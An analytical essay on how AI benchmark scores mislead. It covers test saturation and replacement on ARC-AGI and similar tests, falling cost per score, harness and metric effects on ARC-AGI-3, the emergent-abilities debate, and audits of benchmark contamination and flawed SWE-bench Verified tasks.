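| MMLU | 44% (GPT-3, September 2020) | about 93% (o3, April 2025) | 4 years 7 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 2 years 10 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (several models, January 2025) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | 1 year 8 months |
| FrontierMath | under 2% (several models, November 2024) | 97.6% on Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 1 year 10 months |
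| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | about 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 1 year 6 months |

The rows are not fully comparable. HLE excluded questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so its low launch scores were partly a result of how it was built. Its early scores also come from models working without tools. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its early score covers the original problems, while the latest covers a revised version of Tier 4, a harder group that Epoch added in 2025.

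ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Language models scored 0% in 2020 and made little progress over the next four years. In December 2024, OpenAI showed an early version of o3 that scored nearly 80% at a very high cost. Eight months later, no other model had matched it, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% and GPT-5 scored 65.7%. A line through the record scores would therefore show a sharp jump and then a plateau, while a line through the models that customers could buy would look smoother.

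In early 2025 the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. In August 2025, Grok 4 scored about 16% and GPT-5 scored 9.9%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's public contest reached 24% on a separate private set of tasks, at a cost of 20 cents a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a task, and 54% at $31 a task with extra software that made it revise its answers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC tests, and Alberto Romero notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026) that the charts for the two looked the same. ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), are 95.8% and 98.5%.

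Two people who took the original private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, which leaves almost no room for a higher score. The human reference for ARC-AGI-2 is less precise. Two to ten people tried each task, and at least two untrained members of the public solved it. This shows that some people can solve each task, but it doesn't give a typical person's score.

### Replacing a full test

When scores on a test approach the maximum, researchers build a harder test, and the old and new scores don't form one series. The August 2025 figures include four models that took both ARC tests.

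| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 16.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| Grok 4 | about 68% | about 16% |

Between Nano and Mini, a gain of 20 points on the old test corresponds to 1 point on the new one. Between Mini and GPT-5, about 2 points on the old test correspond to 1 on the new. Between GPT-5 and Grok 4, about 2 points on the old test correspond to about 6 on the new. No fixed conversion would therefore let us continue the old line on the new chart, though both tests rank the models in the same order. Some statistical methods try to recover the sizes of the gaps from models that were run on both tests, but they need enough such models. Developers withdraw old models, which then can't be run on new tests.

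A replacement benchmark also starts with low scores by design. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and HLE excluded questions that models could already answer. Low first scores therefore reflect the choice of tasks at least as much as the models' ability. A chart of launch scores would make AI appear to start over every year or two, even if models were improving steadily.

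Smaller breaks in a score history occur when a benchmark keeps its name but changes version. In September 2026 OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on version 1.1 of the coding test FrontierCode and version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Mowshowitz's list of the graphs for the November launch has versions 2.0 and 5.0.1. The September page does not include MMLU, and the November list has none of the six tests in the first table. A reader who wants to compare new models with those of 2023 has to run the old tests, on which the new models will all score about the same.

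### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI instead measures how much it costs to reach a given score, rather than how high the score is. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds the cheapest model that reaches each score at each date on five benchmarks (two of mathematics, one of science, and two of chess and other game puzzles). The cost includes all the *tokens* the model uses, which are the small pieces of text that companies charge for.

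Their best-known figure concerns the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model released on January 31, 2025 reached that score for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. The 75% is corrected for guessing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, it corresponds to 81.25% correct answers, because a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest gets a quarter of the remaining 25% right.

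The price in the GPQA example fell faster than average, by 80-fold a year or more. Over all five benchmarks, the price fell about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, that leaves 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the starting price, which is the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye report. Prices fall fastest just after models first reach a score, by about 66% a quarter, and slow to about 32% a quarter two years later. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors arrive.

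Dollars have a true zero, so we can say that a score costs 13 times less, but we can't say that a model is 13 times more capable. The cost can also keep falling after the score has stopped rising. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for 51 cents a task. In November 2026 the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.5% for 6 cents. The score can rise by at most 2.5 more points, but the cost could still halve many times. Developers have begun to advertise cost along with scores. The first result in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is a score 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz observes that in most of the launch graphs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have similar best scores, and OpenAI's models reach any given score far more cheaply, though OpenAI chose the graphs.

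The method still depends on a framework, because the choice of test changes the result. Prices fell by 39 to 43% a quarter for the game puzzles and 50 to 52% for mathematics. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists further limits that Epoch acknowledges. Developers may train models specifically for the tests, and real customers don't always switch to the cheapest model. Prices also differ from the companies' own costs, so selling at a loss makes progress look faster. The method can't record the arrival of a new ability, because there is no earlier price to compare.

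*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but finds that the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and a statistical estimate of each model's quality. It finds that the posted price per token fell by about half in a year at constant quality. The buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token dropped. Much of the gap with Epoch's estimate probably arises because Epoch assumes a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that is good enough.

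As one check, Zhu removed the benchmarks that others had flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means no change), but the yearly fall in the price index changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a measured fall of 0.73. Two sets of tests can rank models almost identically and still give very different estimates of how fast prices are falling, because those estimates depend on the distances between models.

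### Moving goalposts

When AI systems master a test, some people call it progress. Others decide the test was never a good one, and the first group accuses them of moving the goalposts. The dispute has financial consequences because Microsoft has certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reaches *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most economically valuable work. Under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must confirm any claim to have reached it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel will decide.

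The case for reading saturation as progress is that people tend to devalue a test once machines pass it. Chess was treated as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered less. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text, was the main standard for decades, but GPT-4.5 got little news coverage when it passed in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each such skill as mechanical to keep something distinctive for themselves. A writer in Scientific American describes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. If every success is taken to show that the test was bad, no success can count as evidence against the doubter's position.

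In 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that slow or absent progress on problems that are easy for humans but unsolved by the best models was strong evidence against AGI arriving very soon. Its first example was o3's 3%. Eighteen months later the score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%. The premise of slow progress was wrong for that example, though this doesn't settle when AGI will arrive.

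The other side's best argument is that chess skill is decent evidence of general ability in people, but not necessarily in machines. People who play chess at a high level tend to be good at planning, concentrating and learning many other things. Deep Blue had none of those other abilities. Its victory showed that the link between chess and thinking fails for some machines, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. That is a good reason to drop chess as a test, just as a doctor has good reason to stop relying on a symptom that turns out to have a harmless cause in some patients.

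Chollet and colleagues argue that current systems reliably master a domain when their training data cover it well and success on the task can be checked. Systems can therefore score near the maximum on a test whose private tasks resemble its public ones without having the general skill it was built to detect. They believe this has happened to some degree with their own tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't measure how much. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on the ARC Prize Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, within six months of the test's launch, under one of two setups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation's organizers replied that a near-maximum score doesn't prove AGI, because the benchmark's closed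 puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which set records on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, also support the foundation's view. The software and media company Every reported that nobody on its 30-person team who tried the model switched back to it.

A successor test can help show whether a high benchmark score reflects a general skill or a narrow one. If the skill is general, the model should also do fairly well on new tasks that people find no harder to learn. GPT-5 scored two thirds on ARC-AGI-1 but a tenth on ARC-AGI-2, even though untrained people could solve every task in the second set. This supports the view that the skill was narrow, at least for the models of 2025. GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both, as expected if its skill were general, but by then ARC-AGI-2 had been in use for over a year and developers had had time to prepare for it.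 The cleanest evidence is therefore a model's score on a test released after its training ended.

Chollet has also proposed a standard for AGI that can stay fixed while the tests change. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This answers the complaint about shifting standards, since he committed to it before the latest results. The standard is one-sided, however, because it gives AI no credit for tasks that people find hard, such as FrontierMath problems that few people alive could solve. A system could be far more useful than any human expert and still fail the standard because of one simple puzzle.

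## Controlled comparisons: the same model under different test conditions

Changes in AI scores over time can reflect changes in the tests, settings and software as well as in the models. Testers can separate these effects by running one model twice on the same tasks and changing one part of the evaluation framework between runs. If the score hardly changes, it depends mostly on the model, as the fixed-metric view assumes. If it changes a lot, the score means little to readers who don't know which framework was used.

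The most informative recent case is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 as the successor to its two colored-grid tests. The foundation has run several models on it under two harnesses and published both sets of scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that the games, like the first ARC puzzles, would need only Core Knowledge.

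The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its contest. The public games are easier, so scores on different sets are not comparable.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game once, without instructions. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, though a typical person does not finish them all. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%.

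### Counting actions

Those percentages depend on how many actions a model takes to complete each level, so they are not shares of games finished. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. For each level a model completes, the scoring rule divides this baseline by the model's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it took 100, it would earn 1%, but the test stops a model after about five times the human baseline. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but no game can score above 100%.

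Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level, at human speed, in 4 of the 55 games would score about 0.5%, which was the record at launch.

People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so 100% represents a better player than the average tester. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The popular summary of the launch, humans 100% and AI under 1%, compared the share of games that somebody could finish with the AI's efficiency in actions. The gap is still very large if the human score is 48%.

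### What the harness keeps

The foundation first tested every model with the same minimal software, which it now calls the Standard harness. The harness shows the model the grid, takes one action from the reply, and carries the reply's visible text into the next turn. The model gets no tools and can keep only the notes it writes.

Current models do most of their reasoning in private text before the visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the Standard harness discarded this text after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history has room for about 42 screens.

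OpenAI looked into the harness because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize had already studied recordings of an earlier OpenAI model in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. For each public game, ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy and used AI coding tools to look for where the model's reasoning went wrong. OpenAI's researchers saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's play but traced much of it to the harness, which gave the model a list of its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

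They ran the model again with two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private text from one turn to the next. *Compaction* summarizes a history that has grown too long, whereas the Standard harness cuts off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI published only a combined score for the two settings, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

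The gain within the public set is solid evidence of a harness effect, but OpenAI's 38.3% was soon used in a weaker comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored that month on the harder semi-private games. Under the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised the score by the same proportion on both sets, it would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. This estimate is crude, but it is enough to undermine the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol leads.

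The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the foundation had originally tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's connection already offered. If so, the two companies' models had not faced the same conditions even under a single harness. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, replied that testers should not use software that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

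### The same model, twice

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it under both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and total cost on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
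|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The model is the same in every row. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort setting: with effort set to none, the adapter run still beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

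Effort also matters much less under the adapter. Raising it from none to max increases the score by 27.5 points under the Standard harness and by about 2 under the adapter. One reason may be that extra thinking helps more when a model has to rebuild its understanding on every turn. Another may be that the adapter scores, at 97% and above, leave little room for improvement. Even under the Standard harness, more effort did not always help, since low effort scored worse than none.

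In the bottom row, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain would have come from compaction or some other difference between the two programs. Runs with only one feature switched on would show which feature matters.

The result also held for two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, in the foundation's November figures, which Mowshowitz quotes. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's own experiment on the public games, and the other rows use the semi-private games.

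| Model | Standard | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The last three models rank in the same order under both harnesses, which supports the fixed-metric view, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 15.4 points on the Standard scores and by 1.8 on the adapter scores. Someone who had only the adapter scores would conclude that OpenAI's best model barely improved between September and November, while the Standard scores show a gain of 7.6 points. The adapter runs do show progress in price, since GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score cost $4,100, less than a quarter of what its predecessor needed for 99.9%.

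### Comparing across harnesses

The best-known figures from the September launch were 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had compared the two. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. Astra is still far ahead, but about 37 of the 92 points between the best-known figures came from the change of software.

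A less obvious mistake is to compare GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score with the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores. Fable came out in November 2026, about a week before Astra. The list has it at 97.72%, and Astra's Standard score is 70.3%, so Fable would seem far ahead. But the list doesn't name the harness. It appears to use each model's best score under either one, since it lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, which is Astra's adapter score.

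On that reading, Fable's 97.72% is probably an adapter score too, and the fair comparison is with Astra's 100.00%, which is about 2 points higher. Ranking the two models on the common software would require a Standard score for Fable, which the list doesn't include.

A 2-point lead amounts to little more than one of the 55 games. Larger gaps between Standard scores also need caution. If we treat the games as a sample from a larger pool, and suppose that models mostly either solve a game or fail it, the margin of error on GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is about 12 points either way. That is more than the 7.6 points by which it beat GPT-6 Astra. Both models played the same games, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, but we would need the results for each game to know by how much.

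The *Results* list has the same flaw as the popular comparison. One column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the first figure matches a Standard score and the second matches an adapter score. A trend line through the column would show a change of software as progress by the models.

Using only Standard scores removes most of this problem, but the Standard harness has changed too. The foundation linked to a new version of the default instructions when it announced Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.5%, a record at the time (its posts are copied in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The launch version told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, while the new one explicitly invited them to write down what to keep. The foundation also announced a fixed spending limit per game in the same posts. The clearer instructions could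 account for some of the rise in Standard scores after March, but such a small change is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.5% to over 70%.

Reasoning effort also complicates comparisons on other tests. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its max setting, but ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a security test, from 5.5% to 11.5% after the GPT-6 launch. The higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels but had time to test Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one.

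### Which score is the model's ability?

The foundation argues for a neutral harness because it worries that the test could otherwise measure the intelligence of the harness's author instead of the model's. A person who has studied the games can write software full of useful strategies, and a model using that software would score well without being any more general. To illustrate the extreme case, the foundation released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on the public games.

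The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that success with specially engineered software doesn't carry over to new games, let alone to other kinds of problem. Two games are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, although the paper describes the same split across the whole set.

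The first of those games also counts against the foundation's position. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grid and choose the right moves, so its 0.0% without the harness was a poor guide to what it could do. A low score shows that a model failed under certain conditions, and the same model may score high under better ones. TNW mentions an even larger effect, a harness from Nvidia that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but clearing a level is an easier standard than the benchmark's score, which also counts actions.

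OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone, and that discarding a model's reasoning is as much a design choice as keeping it. OpenAI trains its models to rely on earlier reasoning and sells them with that reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that rarely occur in actual use. OpenAI adds that it had previously been surprised by a low public score, then found that the tester's generic software dropped the reasoning.

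The two sides therefore mean different things by a model's ability. The foundation means what a model can do in an unfamiliar situation, using the same plain interface as every other model and only its own notes. OpenAI means what the model can do under the conditions its developer trained it for. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning doesn't resolve this disagreement, because someone must still decide whether the system that learns includes the software that stores its thoughts.

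The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position on memory. The foundation's testers had no notepad and could not run code, but they did remember what they had been thinking a moment before. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that none of them had. The same reasoning rules out harnesses that add tools, and the foundation applied it to PRO-LONG, a harness in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a route finder, then a combat solver and a program to predict the patrols. The foundation treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

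A neutral interface is best for comparing companies, since an adapter score also reflects how well a company's engineers manage long histories. But the interface is not completely neutral. The foundation acknowledges in its paper that a model could be using tools on the company's side of the connection, where no tester can see them. It also predicts that companies will build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems, as happened when step-by-step reasoning went from a prompting technique to a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI made compaction automatic for every request, its Standard score would probably rise even if the network and the foundation's software stayed the same.

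Chollet's distinction between custom software and general settings seems the right way to decide what to allow. The adapter contains no information about the games, so a score of 99.9% with it can't come from hints by a designer who had studied them. The foundation now publishes both scores, and which one matters depends on the decision. The adapter score is more useful to a customer who will use the developer's settings. It is also more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, because a Standard score may miss an ability that a routine setting brings out.

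### Changing only the metric

A different harness changes what the model does, whereas a different metric can change the score even when every output stays the same. Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, the model gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). This rises to 11% at 0.8, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99.

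Per-token accuracy improves steadily from 50% to 80%, 95% and 99%, with smaller gains each time, while whole-answer accuracy starts near zero, rises slightly, and then jumps 49 points. Answer length determines where the jump occurs. For a 100-token answer, the model with 95% per-token accuracy succeeds 0.6% of the time, and the model with 99% succeeds 37% of the time.

This arithmetic was at the center of a dispute about *emergent abilities*. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance but performance jumped in larger ones, and wrote that these abilities could not be predicted from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric often produced the jump.

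"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that sudden jumps in ability can result from the choice of metric, and it tests this in three ways. The first test gave arithmetic problems to models of different sizes from the GPT-3 family. Scores rose sharply with size when only perfect answers counted, but improved smoothly when the metric was the number of wrong tokens. With many more questions, the small models scored low but above zero on the strict metric, where a smaller test had shown zero. The second test examined a large public collection of tasks and found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. For some of the multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared when the same outputs were rescored with a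 metric that gives partial credit for confidence in the correct option. The third test used a strict metric to produce similar jumps in image-processing networks, where none had been reported.

The result is strong evidence that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. It doesn't show that the strict metric is wrong. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a model can become useful suddenly even if its underlying skill grows gradually. The smooth metric is better for a forecaster because it shows improvement while the strict score is still near zero. The argument doesn't cover every case, since Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) reported jumps at particular levels of prediction error that remained under smoother metrics.

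ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule can create the same illusion. Suppose three successive models finish every level with 5, 2.5 and 1.25 times as many actions as a human. Each new model halves the number of actions, but the rule squares the ratio of human to model actions, so the scores are 4%, 16% and 64%, and the second gain looks four times as large as the first. Without the squaring, the models would score 20%, 40% and 80%. If the rule counted only completed levels, all three would score 100%. The foundation chose to square the ratio because it considered half credit too generous for a model that takes twice as many actions as a person.

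Squaring could therefore account for part of the rise from under 1% in March to 62.7% under the Standard harness in September, but the foundation's observations suggest that this part is small. Before launch, it expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won, but it found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. If few runs fall in between, the squared rule, the plain ratio and a simple count of completed levels will give similar totals, and the rise mostly reflects more games solved.

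At the top of the scale, however, the choice of metric matters again. Under the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its max setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The scoring rule caps the credit for using fewer actions, so a successor that needed only half as many as Astra would still score about 100%. The raw number of actions has a true zero and could keep falling until it reached the minimum each game requires.

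The cost comparison depends just as much on the reference point. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, 27 times as much. The foundation also calculates that electricity equivalent to the energy a tester's brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game. By that standard, the model costs about 500,000 times as much as a person.

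## Audits: how benchmark scores mislead

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both take the same test under the same harness, for instance because one was trained on the answers. Researchers have audited benchmarks, leaderboards and academic papers for this and other problems. Most of the problems they found make AI systems look better than they are, but one habit of academic authors makes the systems look worse.

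### Leaked test questions

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the public web, where most benchmarks are posted. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberate contamination. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 15,000 ordinary practice examples and averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A second copy, trained on 10,000 such examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A third, trained on 1.2 million uncontaminated examples, averaged 61.2%. In this setup, contamination raised the average score by about 11 points, less than the almost 19 points gained from much more uncontaminated training.

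Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so auditors usually rely on indirect evidence. One method is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 tasks from the coding test DeepSWE with scores on altered versions, which have different requirements or starting code and updated tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. We would expect such drops if the models had memorized parts of the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Timing human programmers on both versions would help separate the two explanations.

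A second method uses the model's cut-off date, when its training data end. If a model does better on questions published before that date than on later ones, auditors suspect that the older questions leaked. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable this sign is, using 1,643 multi-step problems that an AI model wrote from a collection of 20,277 mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers published after their cut-off dates, and on average did 2.2 points better.

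The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three models to fill them in. This time all three scored lower on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. With abstracts from an earlier study, the drops were 3.5 to 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since a blanked-out abstract repeats sentences the model may have seen and a rewritten problem does not. So a model trained on the source of a question may show no drop at its cut-off date, and finding no drop does not establish that the training data were clean.

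*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a much more direct method, which works on *base models* (models that have only been pretrained). The auditors showed a base model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Base models tend to continue patterns, so it is normal for them to invent more questions in the same format. But ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with the official answers. In one case it reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble". The auditors counted a question as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the official answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

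| Base model | Share of HumanEval (a Python test) leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The evidence that ERNIE trained on test questions is about as strong as such evidence gets, since nobody would guess a typo. It is less clear that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models, because the last column counts every leaked question as wrong, even those ERNIE could have solved on its own. The published figures allow a rough check on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the auditors found that 80.1% of the questions had leaked. ERNIE scored 91.2% on the whole test, and 17.2% when the leaked questions earned nothing. It therefore solved about 86% of the questions that were not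 found to have leaked and 92% of those that were, which would mean that recall added only a few points. This check is also imperfect, since a model can memorize a question without ever reciting it. The audit does establish that ERNIE's first place can't be trusted.

Commercial models are harder to examine from outside. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) uses five recent models' responses through public interfaces to give them contamination scores, and compares the scores for older tests with those for datasets from after 2025. For all five models, the contamination score for MMLU was no higher than for the newer datasets. MMLU has been on the web since 2020, so this probably reflects the limits of the method more than clean training data. The paper presents the audit as exploratory.

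### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

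OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description never mentioned. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests covered more than the task described. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

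The 59.4% of audited tasks that were flawed amount to 82, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%, even if the 362 unaudited tasks were all fine. As with MMLU, a much higher score would be suspicious. OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it.

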